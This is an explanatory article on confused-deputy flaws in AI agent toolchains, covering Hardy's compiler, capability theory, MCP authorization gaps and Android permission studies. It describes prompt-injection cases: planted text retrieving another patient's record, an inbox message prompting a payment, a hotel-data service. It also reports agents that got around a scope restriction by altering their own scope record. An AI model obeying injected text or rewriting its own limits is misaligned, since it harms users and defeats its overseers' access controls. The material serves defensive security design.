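# Privileged helper tools as confused deputies in AI agent toolchains

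## What privileged helpers do and how their authority gets misused

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that runs it. It acts by calling tools, which are programs that read a file, query a database or run a command. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Other software does much of the work in that loop. Package managers install libraries, converters turn one file format into another, and build services compile and publish code. A program's authority is everything it can bring about, directly or through other programs. A helper is a program that does work for an agent and has authority that the agent lacks.

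Helpers hold extra authority for ordinary reasons. For example, a build service may need a password to publish finished software. An administrator who doesn't want an agent to have that password can give it to the service and let the agent submit jobs. This works as long as the service uses the password only for results the requester is entitled to. A helper is a confused deputy when a requester gets it to use its authority for anything else. The systems designer Norm Hardy introduced the name in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), so the problem is decades older than AI agents.

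### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to convert a scanned contract to text and to install a library.

The model usually runs on a remote server and has no access to the developer's disk. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* explains that the model can only request a tool. It does this by replying with structured text that gives the tool's name and the values to use. Nothing has happened on the developer's machine yet, so no permissions there apply.

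The agent software runs on the developer's machine. It parses the model's reply, executes the tool call with the developer's own permissions, and adds the result to the messages the model reads next. The engineer David Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs by default "with the permissions of a real user".

To install the library, the agent software starts a package manager through a tool that runs shell commands. The package manager may run in a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network a process can reach. Codex has the operating system launch each command with reduced permissions, and every process that the command starts inherits the limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation lists package managers among those processes. A package manager started this way is therefore not a privileged helper, because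 it can do only what the agent's other commands can do. As of October 2026, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes a similar sandbox that is off by default. Without it, the package manager has the developer's full access.

The package manager may in turn contact a package mirror, an internal server that fetches and stores packages so that other machines don't have to contact the public registry. The mirror fully qualifies as a helper because it runs under its own account and can reach places the agent's machine cannot.

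The converter in this example is also a privileged helper. The developer has installed it as a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In Claude Code, local MCP servers run outside the shell sandbox with the user's full access. Two programs working for the same agent on one laptop can therefore have quite different authority, depending only on how they were started. According to the Vermont guide, the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything the agent reads.

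The converter is a separate process, so the request reaches it by interprocess communication, the channels programs use to send each other requests and data. MCP messages travel over either a program's standard input and output or the web protocol HTTP, as *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) describes. A message might name a file to read and a place to put the text, but it lacks any standard statement of who is ultimately asking. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap.

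Finally, the operating system checks whether the *converter* may open those files, without applying the agent's sandbox restrictions. If the converter contacts a remote service, the service checks the converter's credentials and receives no information about the agent that prompted the request. Anthropic's documentation warns in general terms that a local service that requires no authentication can act outside the sandbox on behalf of a command inside it.

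A list of an agent's permissions understates what the agent can do. Alan Karp, a specialist in access control, explained the difference between permission and authority in Nicol's mailing-list thread *Permity* (2026). A program may have permission only to call a service, but if the service updates a database in response, the program has the authority to make that update. If the service's behavior changes, the program's authority changes too, even though its permissions stay the same.

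### Hardy's compiler

Hardy's story took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, about eleven years before he published it. He called it "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

A compiler there was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy's team had also modified the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, the team gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write files in its own home directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL.

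A user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system allowed it, and debugging text overwrote the billing information. Hardy does not say that the user meant any harm, and the mechanism works the same way whether or not they did.

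The obvious fixes all fail. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but then someone would have to add a check for each new sensitive file. The output code was correct until the team added the licence, and to notice the change, someone would have had to review every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

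Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters". It got some of its authority from the user who ran it and some from its licence. It was meant to use the licence for statistics and the user's authority for debugging output, but it couldn't specify which one a request relied on. Each request to the operating system contained a file name and an operation, and it succeeded if either source of authority was enough. Authority that a program uses automatically, without specifying which permission it is relying on, is called *ambient authority*. Agents' tools often have a lot of it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists what tools in cloud systems may inherit from their surroundings, including passwords and access keys, the right to run commands, and a route to internal services.

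Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for a request, which would have prevented the accident. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs could have authority over things other than files. Hardy preferred to solve the problem with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and permit its use.

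In a common retelling, such as UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler itself updates the billing file, so it needs access to the file it ruins. In Hardy's version, the compiler had no reason to touch the billing file, and limiting its licence to STAT would have saved the bills. But a user could still have named STAT as the output file, and Hardy points out that STAT needs protecting too.

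### Trojan horses and ordinary bugs

Hardy mentions a "companion problem", the Trojan horse. The US standards institute NIST defines it in its glossary entry *trojan horse* as a program that seems useful but has a hidden and potentially malicious function, and that sometimes works by exploiting the legitimate authorizations of whoever runs it. In such cases a hostile program uses its victim's authority, whereas a confused deputy is an honest program that a harmful request leads to misuse its own.

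Installing a library can go wrong in either way. If the library contains an install script (code that the package manager runs automatically during installation) that steals the developer's passwords, the script is a Trojan horse. If a legitimate installation service overwrites a system directory for an agent that has no right to change it, the service is a confused deputy. People also use "Trojan horse" more loosely. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, notes that almost any malicious code can be called a Trojan horse, since its author has to disguise it for someone else to run it.

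An ordinary bug in privileged software is also different from a confused deputy. Suppose an image converter mishandles a malformed image, letting the image's creator run code with the converter's permissions. The converter's programmers never intended this and can fix the faulty code, whereas Hardy's compiler did what its code was meant to do. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for coding agents in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*. They list classical software faults, which in their view agents merely accelerate, and discuss the confused deputy under its own heading.

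Coding errors and confused deputies can overlap. One fault on their list is path traversal, in which a crafted file name leads a program out of the directory it should stay in. This is clearly a coding error, but the program also ends up using its authority for someone who lacks it. Mark Miller, another contributor to Nicol's thread, describes the confused deputy as one of many faults in which a participant ends up with more authority than anyone intended.

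### Three questions for any case

These cases differ in who made the request, whose authority the helper used, and whether the helper could distinguish the two. At Tymshare, a user made the request, the licence provided the authority, and the compiler could not distinguish that authority from the user's own. With a Trojan horse, the person who runs the program is also the person whose authority it uses, so there is no mismatch. With the malformed image, the converter never reached the step of choosing whose authority to use.

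*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) turns the first two questions into a formal condition. Let $R$ be the set of permitted pairs of a subject and a resource. A confused-deputy attack occurs when an agent $a$ accesses a resource $r$ for a user $u$, and

$$(u, r) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (a, r) \in R.$$

In the framework's example, an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent is allowed to open the database and answers the request.

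Taken alone, the condition also covers legitimate services. Karp's other example in the *Permity* thread is a web server that reads somebody's home page from a file and shows it to visitors. The server has permission to read the file and the visitors do not, so the condition is met, even though showing the page is the server's job. Any useful gateway would also meet it. The salary case is wrong because the employee was not entitled to the *result* by any route, and a table of who may open which resource does not contain that fact. "Who asked?" therefore has to cover what the requester was supposed to be able to obtain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) adds further questions, such as for what task and through which chain of delegation the request was made.

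A helper can fail the third question in more than one way. Tymshare's system had the invoker's authority available, but the compiler could not tie a particular request to it. Many MCP servers do not identify the caller at all. Huang and colleagues analysed 6,137 MCP servers and judged 2,846 (46.4%) insecure because authorization was missing, cached or reused from one call to the next. A typical insecure server obtains access to an account once, stores the result and applies it to every later caller. The figure counts weaknesses found by automated analysis, with live checks of some cases, and does not measure how often anyone has exploited them.

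### The agent as deputy and as requester

An agent can be on either side of this relationship. It is the deputy when it holds a user's authority and reads text that strangers wrote. Prompt injection is any part of such text that the agent takes as an instruction. It is *direct* when it arrives in the input to the model, and *indirect* when it sits in a document, search result or tool response that the agent retrieves while working. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) writes in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that the attacker in the indirect case "controls content, not code". Hegelich and colleagues apply Hardy's two masters directly to agents. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever text or tool description the agent last retrieved. The parallel holds up well because agent software by default puts a tool's response into the model's context as trusted input.

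The damage an agent can do depends on the authority it holds. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes between agents that act with authority delegated by the user and agents that act under their own identity. One common kind of GitHub access token gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. An agent with its own identity can also become a confused deputy without any injected text, as the salary example shows.

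The main subject here is the other position, in which the agent is the less privileged requester and its helper is the deputy. This arrangement fits Pirch and colleagues' comparison with operating systems, which likens the model to an untrusted user, the agent software to the kernel, and tools to the system calls through which a user's program reaches privileged functions.

The security firm Quarkslab built a small demonstration of a medical assistant. The flaw was in one of its tools, which returned the record of whichever patient the model specified. Stricter instructions to the model stopped a direct request for another patient's record, but text planted in a document still obtained it. Quarkslab then changed the tool to take the patient's identity from the logged-in session, or to check the model's choice against that session. The same injection then failed, even under the original, weaker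 instructions. Because Quarkslab built the application for this purpose, it is not evidence of how common the flaw is, but it does show why the fix belongs in the tool rather than the model.

A helper may itself be an agent. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a compromised low-privilege agent that sends a forged message to a more privileged agent, which accepts the message as legitimate and acts on it.

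The two positions can also form a chain. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a coding assistant reads an issue report containing hostile text, the text leads it to call a file tool, and the tool uses its own access to return a secret. The sorting questions then apply to each link. At the first link, a stranger made the request, and the agent used its user's authority to call the tool. At the second, the agent made the request, and the tool used its access to local files. Defending one link leaves the other open. Even if an agent ignored every injected instruction, it could still send a careless request to a helper that checks nothing. A helper that checked the agent's rights perfectly would still carry out any injected request within those rights.

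## Theoretical work on why deputies get confused and what prevents it

### Hardy's repairs and the capability solution

Before Hardy turned to capabilities, every repair he considered left the compiler with a file name from one place and a permission from another. The name checks failed because a file name does not indicate who may use it.

Special cases in the operating system's own rules also caused trouble. Hardy recalls that each clause allowing programs to open a new category of files created security holes in previously secure programs, and each restriction broke working programs. The last time he wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

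A system call that let the compiler "switch hats" between its two authorities came closer to a solution, but it covered only those two, and a programmer still had to pick the right one before each request.

In the capability solution, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler writes to that file. The compiler has its own capability for writing statistics to STAT, so it doesn't need to know any file names. A user who isn't allowed to write to BILL or STAT has no capability for that file to give the compiler. Hardy attributes the accident to Tymshare's use of separate mechanisms for telling the compiler which file to write and for authorizing the writing.

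Hardy reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. He was an architect at a company with its own capability system, KeyKOS, so this is not an independent comparison. He also warns that systems that added capabilities on top of traditional permissions sometimes had the disadvantages of both.

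### Least privilege and complete mediation

Thirteen years before Hardy's article, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles that security engineers still teach, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Two apply directly to deputies. *Least privilege* means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. *Complete mediation* means that the system must check that every access to every object is authorized.

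Tymshare's compiler violated least privilege because its licence covered a whole directory when it needed to write only one file there, STAT. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do but doesn't prevent the confusion, so even a licence limited to STAT would have left that file exposed.

Complete mediation is a subtler case, because the operating system did check the compiler's request to open BILL. Saltzer and Schroeder add that the principle requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Tymshare's system identified the compiler as the requester, but it could not identify the user as the source of the file name. A helper that cannot identify which agent is calling it has the same gap. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise skepticism about any design that saves time by storing the result of an earlier check. Some of the MCP servers that Huang and colleagues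 judged insecure cached one caller's authorization and applied it to the next.

### Whether access lists and capabilities are equivalent

Most operating systems keep permissions in access control lists, which record for each resource who may use it. A capability system instead gives each program references to the resources it may use. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), attack the common belief that these are two ways of storing the same information. The belief comes from a picture called the access matrix, and they use this small example:

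| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

Each column of an access matrix is an access list, and each row is one subject's set of capabilities. At any given moment, both hold the same information.

Access lists and capabilities give different results when one subject works for another. Suppose Bob is a program that handles files for Alice, and Alice asks for the contents of /etc/motd, which she has no permission to read. With access lists, she sends Bob the file's name, the system finds "read" in Bob's cell of the access matrix, and Alice receives the contents. With capabilities, her own cell is empty, so she has no reference to send. If she wants Bob to write to /u/markm/foo, which she can write to herself, capabilities let her include her write reference in the request. With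 access lists, somebody has to add Bob to the file's list, and Bob can then write there no matter who asks.

The matrix doesn't show this because it omits how its cells change and how subjects refer to resources. Access lists point from resources to subjects, so a subject needs a separate system of names to say which resource it wants. Miller and colleagues define seven properties, A to G, that capture the differences. The table gives the first six for access lists and for two common models of capabilities.

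| Property | Access lists | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Designating a resource always conveys authority over it | no, and cannot | no | yes |
| B. Subjects can create new subjects | not in practice | yes | yes |
| C. Subjects manage their own authorities | not in practice | yes | yes |
| D. A subject must select the authority it uses | no | yes | yes |
| E. Resources can also be subjects | unspecified | no | yes |
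| F. Passing on an authority requires access to the recipient | unspecified | no | yes |

All three have Property G, the ability to create new resources as the system runs. This property excludes "POSIX capabilities", a Unix mechanism that shares the name but offers only a fixed set of broad powers.

Part of the dispute is about what a capability is. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines it as an unforgeable ticket, which resembles a key that its holder can copy and give to anyone. Miller and colleagues argue that nearly all real capability systems use object capabilities, where a capability is a reference to an object and messages travel only along such references. Alice therefore cannot pass anything to Bob unless she already has a reference to him, which answers the old objection that capabilities spread without control. She can also give Bob a reference to a forwarding object and later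 disable the forwarding, which answers the objection that capabilities cannot be taken back.

Properties A and D matter most for deputies. Without D, authority is ambient, and a program that can't tell its authorities apart can't keep each one for its proper purpose. Even with D, a program that tries every authority it holds until one works will sometimes act for someone who has no right to the resource. Property A prevents this because the request itself carries the authority it needs. Miller and colleagues conclude that where A holds, nobody can confuse a deputy by designating a resource they have no right to use. They also concede that no security model prevents people from writing bad programs.

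*ACLs don't* makes the more sweeping argument that access lists cannot produce correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the necessary information is lost as messages pass from one party to the next. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that access lists are attractive in practice because an administrator can list the people who may use a resource and reason about them by name. This works well for employees but badly for thousands of short-lived programs acting for one another.

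### What capabilities provably prevent

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), found that capability systems prevent some confused deputy attacks but not others. University courses often teach that cap

abilities prevent the problem entirely. The lecture slides *Capabilities* (2023), for example, go through Hardy's story and conclude that the problem does not arise in a capability system.

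A formal proof that access control is not equivalent to capability systems with property A uses a miniature programming language. Every memory location has an owner, every piece of code runs with the authority of some principal, and code may write to a location only if its principal ranks at least as high as the owner. The language has two sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, the system checks permission when code tries to write. Under the capability rules, it checks earlier and stops code from obtaining a write reference it may not use. Both sets prevent unauthorized direct writes, but the access-control rules allow everything the capability rules allow and more, such as storing a reference that the code could not itself write through.

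To define a confused-deputy attack, they leave a hole in a program where an adversary can insert code. Let $E[c](r)$ be the value in location $r$ after program $E$ finishes with adversary code $c$ in the hole. Let $A[c](r)$ be the value there if $c$ runs by itself, from the same starting memory, with only the adversary's authority. The program is free from confused-deputy attacks if, for every $c$ that lets it finish and every location $r$ the adversary wants to change, at least one of these holds:

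$$\text{(1)}\quad E[c'](r) = E[c](r)\ \text{ for every } c' \text{ that lets the program finish}$$

$$\text{(2)}\quad A[c''](r) = E[c](r)\ \text{ for some } c''$$

Under condition (1), the adversary has no influence over what ends up in the location, and under condition (2), it could have put the same value there without a deputy.

Taken literally, this definition would rule out a lot of normal software. In Rajani and colleagues' version of the compiler story, the compiler charges users according to the program they submit, so a user can properly affect the billing record by submitting a longer program. They therefore let a programmer mark a section of code as *endorsed*, meaning that it acts for someone else on purpose, and apply the definition only to stretches of code without such sections. Karp's web server, which shows visitors a file they could not open themselves, needs the same treatment.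 A person has to declare that showing the page is the server's job, because no formula can determine this.

The definition is related to *information-flow integrity*, which requires that untrusted data and code have no influence on protected data. Rajani and colleagues prove that integrity implies freedom from confused-deputy attacks and that the converse is false. For example, a program violates integrity if it copies an untrusted value, present from the start, into a protected location, but there is no confused-deputy attack if the program has no place for adversary code.

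Rajani and colleagues' main result is that whether capabilities prevent an attack depends on how the adversary's influence reaches the protected location. In Hardy's story, the user *explicitly* designates the file. The capability rules stop this because the adversary can never obtain the reference to pass along. In other cases, the deputy already holds the reference, and the adversary influences what the deputy writes through it. Rajani and colleagues call this *implicit* designation, and capabilities do not prevent it. In one of their examples, a deputy copies a value supplied by the adversary into a fixed, protected location. They compare this to a web server passing hostile input to a database. In another, the adversary's input only decides which of two preset values the deputy writes.

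Capabilities prevent every attack if two extra conditions hold. Unendorsed code that ranks above the adversary must contain no built-in write references to the protected locations, and memory must hold no such references when the program starts. Unendorsed deputies therefore never touch the protected locations. Rajani and colleagues say that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Hardy's repaired compiler would meet them only if someone endorsed the part that writes statistics, because that part must hold a capability for STAT.

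This matters for any helper built to do something privileged with material an agent supplies. If a build service publishes an agent's code to a fixed location, a capability can determine where the code goes, but someone has to decide by other means whether it should be published there.

Rajani and colleagues propose tracking provenance instead. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that contributed to it and blocks writing that value to a location whose owner ranks above the label. A simple version tracks only direct copying and still needs conditions on the code and memory. The full version also tracks influence through the program's choices, such as which branch it takes, and stops all confused-deputy attacks without extra conditions. It does this by enforcing information-flow integrity, which is stricter than necessary. In their ten small examples, full tracking stopped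 all five attacks but also blocked two of the five harmless programs.

All of these proofs concern writing. The model lets code read through any read reference it holds, so it does not guarantee that a helper won't disclose a secret, as in the salary example.

### The 2026 definitions and the helper behind an agent

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* formally defines a confused deputy as an agent that uses its own permission to access a resource that its authenticated user isn't allowed to access. Indirect prompt injection differs because the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the action doesn't serve the user's task. On this account, the agent's mistake is to act with its own permissions instead of the user's.

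Adding a helper means comparing three sets of permissions. The condition then gives these answers:

| Situation | User has permission | Agent has permission | Helper has permission | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee asks an agent for salaries | no | yes | no helper | yes |
| Restricted user and agent, privileged helper | no | no | yes | no |
| Authorized user, restricted agent, privileged helper | yes | no | yes | no |

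The last row describes a common arrangement. A developer has permission to change any file on a laptop but restricts the agent to one project folder, and a helper that isn't subject to that restriction takes requests from the agent. Because the developer has permission for every file, nothing the helper does violates the condition, even though the developer restricted the agent deliberately.

One could treat the agent as the user and the helper as the agent. The framework allows this because it gives agents and tools their own permissions. But it requires an authenticated user who started the task, and many helpers cannot authenticate an agent. Its separate category for malicious tools covers only tools that an attacker has compromised, so it excludes an honest helper. The framework also doesn't specify how authorization should carry over when one agent delegates to another, which is an acknowledged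 gap. Its rule that every action must serve the user's task could still flag some bad requests, but applying that rule requires a reliable judgment of purpose, which the framework treats as an ideal that real systems only approximate.

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a definition that does cover helpers. It applies to any requester and any deputy: the requester lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the requester sends a request, and the deputy uses the privilege *as a consequence*. Gallo's remedy is to attach authority to the task and let it only shrink. If $C_0$ is the authority selected at the start and $C_i$ is what remains at step $i$, then

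$$C_{i+1} \subseteq C_i, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad C_n \subseteq C_0.$$

In the laptop example, the agent's step covers only the project folder. The helper's step can cover no more than that, even if the helper is allowed to do more in its other work.

Surapani and colleagues describe a longer chain, in which a user asks an agent to summarize invoices and a message in the inbox contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and cannot detect that a stranger's message caused the request. Under Gallo's rule, no later step could authorize the payment because it was never in $C_0$.

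The proof takes two lines because Gallo assumes most of what a designer would have to build, including unforgeable evidence linking each step to the one before, whose construction is left to other work. Some helpers are also supposed to have more authority than their requesters. For example, an agent may be entitled to have a release published without being entitled to use the publishing password. Gallo handles this by describing privileges as results a requester may cause and translating them into local operations at each step. If the translation allows too much, the helper will do things it shouldn't while still obeying the rule. A person has to decide which results the requester may cause, as with endorsement in the 2016 definition.

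Gallo holds that capabilities fully rule out the confused deputy within a single step. Gallo defines the problem as a deputy using a privilege on a target for which the request gave it no authority. Rajani and colleagues also count influence over the content the deputy writes, which is why their conclusion seems to contradict Gallo's. Gallo sees a remaining weakness in chains, where a program may store a capability from one task and use it in another. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) gives the same reason for going beyond capabilities, namely that a program in a long chain may hold several unrelated sources of authority at once.

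### Whether a language model is inherently confusable

Hardy's solution assumes that the compiler, once it has two capabilities, will use each for its intended purpose. A programmer can ensure this in a compiler, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC blog, 8 December 2025) that nobody can ensure it in a language model.

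David C's argument starts from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Developers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the input separate so that the database never interprets it as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whether that text came from the developer or from a job applicant's CV. David C therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" whose risk developers can reduce but not eliminate.

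This is a reasoned opinion about how current models work, and no one has formally proved it. The post says "I'd argue" at the key point and calls it "very possible" that no complete fix will ever exist. Training a model to favor its user's instructions can make attacks less frequent without refuting the argument, which is about whether a guarantee against them is possible.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) calls a deputy *stochastic* if it holds more authority than the current request needs, chooses among its authorities by a process with no guarantee of correctness, and receives instructions and data through the same channel. The shared channel undermines remedies that rely on the deputy to know whose authority it is using. Testing can't make up for this, because a run of successful trials bounds the failure rate but doesn't rule out failure. Giving a model several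 capabilities would therefore not be enough, since it might use the right one for the wrong purpose.

David C replies in the same post that a system's security need not depend on the model's choice. He recommends safeguards in ordinary software that limit what the system can do. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no access to privileged tools. The rule is simple but restrictive, because much of what people want an email agent to do is read a stranger's email and then act on it for the user.

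Baig and colleagues tested a narrower separation in a service that holds many hotels' data. In the usual design, the agent names a hotel in each call and the service checks whether the agent's credential covers it. If a company runs many hotels, its credential covers all of them, so the check passes even when the task concerns only one. In 41 trials that gave the model a plausible pretext, it requested another hotel's data 26 times, and the service supplied it every time. The researchers then removed the hotel from the tool's inputs and had the service read it from a verified credential, so the agent could no longer name another hotel in a call. In 12 of 56 trials, agents still got around the restriction by altering the record of their own scope, so that record also needs protection from the agent.

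This kind of separation limits what a confused model can reach, but the model can still choose badly among the actions it is allowed to take. David C advises against using a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. Helpers are easier to protect because most converters, package mirrors and build services are ordinary programs. Their programmers can require a capability or check the caller's rights on every request, and those checks work the same way even when the agent has been misled. A helper that contains a language model needs other software to limit its authority, as the agent does.

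## Studies of helpers on desktops, servers and phones

Years before AI agents existed, researchers found many helpers on phones and desktop computers that did not check their callers' rights. Agents now call the same kinds of programs.

### Android apps that lend out their permissions

On a traditional desktop computer, a program has all the access of the user who starts it. Android instead gives each app its own permissions and asks the user to approve the sensitive ones, such as using the camera or sending text messages. Apps can also send requests to one another, so an app without permission to send texts can request that a permitted app send them. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues define permission re-delegation as an app with a permission performing a privileged action for an app without it, without the user's approval.

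A survey of 872 Android apps covered the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. It counted an app as at risk if it had sensitive permissions and an unprotected component that other apps could start in the background. By this measure, 320 apps (37%) were at risk, including 11 of the 16 core apps.

The survey did not cover checks that an at-risk app might make on its callers in its own code. The researchers therefore examined 50 randomly chosen apps with public components and found only one that used such a check to protect a background component.

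To find actual flaws, they wrote a tool that traced function calls inside the at-risk core apps, looking for paths from a public component to a restricted system function. They then tried to exploit each path, counting only attacks whose effects they could observe. They found 15 working attacks on 5 of the 16 core apps, and the attacks gave the user no visible sign. In the Settings app, for example, the on-screen buttons sent messages to a component that switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off, but that component accepted the same messages from any app.

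The Android team confirmed and fixed several of the flaws. Fifteen is a minimum for the core apps, because the tool could not analyze some kinds of code. The study gives no comparable figure for the other 856 apps, since the researchers did not attack them.

### Reducing a helper to its caller's permissions

Felt and colleagues wanted a defence that did not rely on app developers, who had little reason to add checks because attacks did not harm the deputy app itself. They rejected capabilities, which would still have relied on developers because a badly written deputy could use its own instead of its requester's. They also considered tracking the requester's data through the deputy, but some attacks involve no data beyond the request itself, and tracking every indirect influence as well would have slowed programs more than tenfold.

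Their own system, IPC Inspection, puts the rule in the operating system. Let $P_t(D)$ be the permissions of deputy $D$ at time $t$. When requester $R$ sends $D$ a message,

$$P_t(D) = P_{t-1}(D) \cap P_{t-1}(R).$$

The deputy keeps only the permissions it shares with the app that sent the request. If it passes the request on, the next app's permissions shrink in the same way, much as authority does under Gallo's rule. A running copy of an app cannot regain a permission it has lost. To avoid taking permissions away from an app that the user has open, the system starts a separate copy to handle the request. Some apps, such as a music player, cannot run as several copies, so they must either reject callers with too few permissions or lose their own.

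The Android prototype stopped every attack the researchers had built, but it would also have broken legitimate cooperation between apps. Beer Cloud, an app for finding bars that serve a particular beer, used a separate barcode scanner and had no camera permission. Under IPC Inspection, the scanner would lose camera access whenever Beer Cloud called it, so Beer Cloud would have to request a permission it never used directly. The scanner already asked the user before doing anything privileged, so the defence added no security there. ScrobbleDroid, which posts the songs a user has played to a website, would have needed four extra permissions to talk to the phone's music player, although the player's playback service did not use all four.

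A defence meant to limit authority would therefore have led some apps to collect more of it. This would not have been rare, because 11 of 20 randomly chosen apps deliberately offered services to other apps or used theirs. Hardy's compiler would also have lost the ability to record its statistics, because users had no permission to write to STAT.

Felt and colleagues suggested asking the user to approve the combination of requester and deputy when a permission was missing, but they did not build the prompt. *Regulating Access to System Sensors in Cooperating Programs* (2018) describes EnTrust, a later system that prompts the user and explains how the request arose. In one test, the confused deputy was a smart assistant. Under the ordinary system, users saw only that the assistant would capture their screen, while EnTrust's prompt began with the voice command that had led to the request. Although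 EnTrust still depends on people reading its prompts, it improved participants' ability to avoid attacks by 54 to 64%, and none of 1,000 popular apps failed in compatibility tests.

### Android fifteen years later

Android still has confused deputies. In *A Systematic Study of Security Enforcement at Android Inter-Component Boundaries*, Christan (2026) tested Google and open-source Android packages on a phone running Android 17, using an app with only the permissions every app receives automatically. In 97 of 120 evaluations, the protection differed from what Christan expected, and tests on the phone confirmed 54 of those as security gaps. The others included deliberate design choices, crashes and findings from reading code alone. Seven of the 97 involved confused deputies in the narrow sense, meaning privileged components that accessed something for a caller without checking the caller's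 own rights.

Christan picked components that seemed likely to have gaps, so these figures are not failure rates. The comparison between types of component is more useful. Checks held in 8 of 29 evaluations of shared databases and 4 of 14 evaluations of background services, but in none of the 27 evaluations of screens or the 11 of components that receive broadcast messages. Android gives a service the identity of each caller, and it gives database developers ready-made query filters and separate read and write permissions, but a screen often cannot find out which app opened it. Better tools are a plausible explanation for the better checks, but Christan warns that the groups also differ in other ways, so the pattern does not prove that the tools are the cause.

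A check can also be present but let every caller through. Android developers can define their own permissions and require them of any app that accesses their data. Unless the developer picks a stricter setting, Android grants such a permission to every app that requests it, without telling the user. In *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026), Akanji, Egele and Stringhini searched an archive of 5.97 million apps and found 18,475 of these permissions guarding databases that other apps could reach. In 307 pairs of apps, one developer's app contained code that used such a permission to access another developer's data.

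Akanji and colleagues were able to test 39 of the pairs on a phone running Android 16. In all 39, a small probe app with no sensitive permissions of its own read data such as contacts, locations or login credentials. Some of these connections may be intentional, but the user never approved them, and the developer of the calling app may not know about them. The researchers located the calling code for 273 pairs. It came entirely from bundled third-party libraries in 126 of them and entirely from the app's own code in only 10.

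Deputies can also form chains on Android. In *Security Testing of Second Order Permission Re-delegation Vulnerabilities in Android Apps*, Demissie and Ceccato (2020) found 27 flaws in popular apps that involved two deputies in a row. An existing analysis tool found none of them. Reviewers who examine one helper at a time can easily miss such a chain.

### Splitting a program in two

Another approach is to withhold authority from most of a program's code. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes how this was done for OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. An OpenSSH server needs unrestricted "superuser" access for a few operations, such as checking passwords. It must also process complicated data from strangers, and before the change, a programming error in that code could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

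Provos and colleagues split the server into a small privileged process, the *monitor*, and an unprivileged child process that handles all communication with the network. Before login, the child runs under an otherwise unused account and can see only an empty directory. It has to ask the monitor for anything privileged, and it can make three types of request:

- **Information.** The child asks a question, such as whether a password is correct, and the monitor sends back the answer.
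- **A capability.** The monitor opens something the child is not allowed to open, such as a terminal, and hands over the open reference by file-descriptor passing, a standard Unix mechanism.
- **A change of identity.** After login, the child needs the permissions of the user who logged in, which Unix does not let an unprivileged process take for itself. The child hands its working data to the monitor and exits, and the monitor starts a new child under the user's account.

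The design assumes that an attacker may already control the child. The monitor tracks the stage of the login and accepts only the requests that belong to that stage. At the start, the child can make only two requests, once each, and both are needed to set up encryption. If the child sends a request that is not allowed, the monitor shuts down. The monitor also decides itself whether a login has succeeded, and it never releases the server's private key. It signs what the child sends and returns the signature, much as a build service can publish an agent's code without revealing the service's password to the agent.

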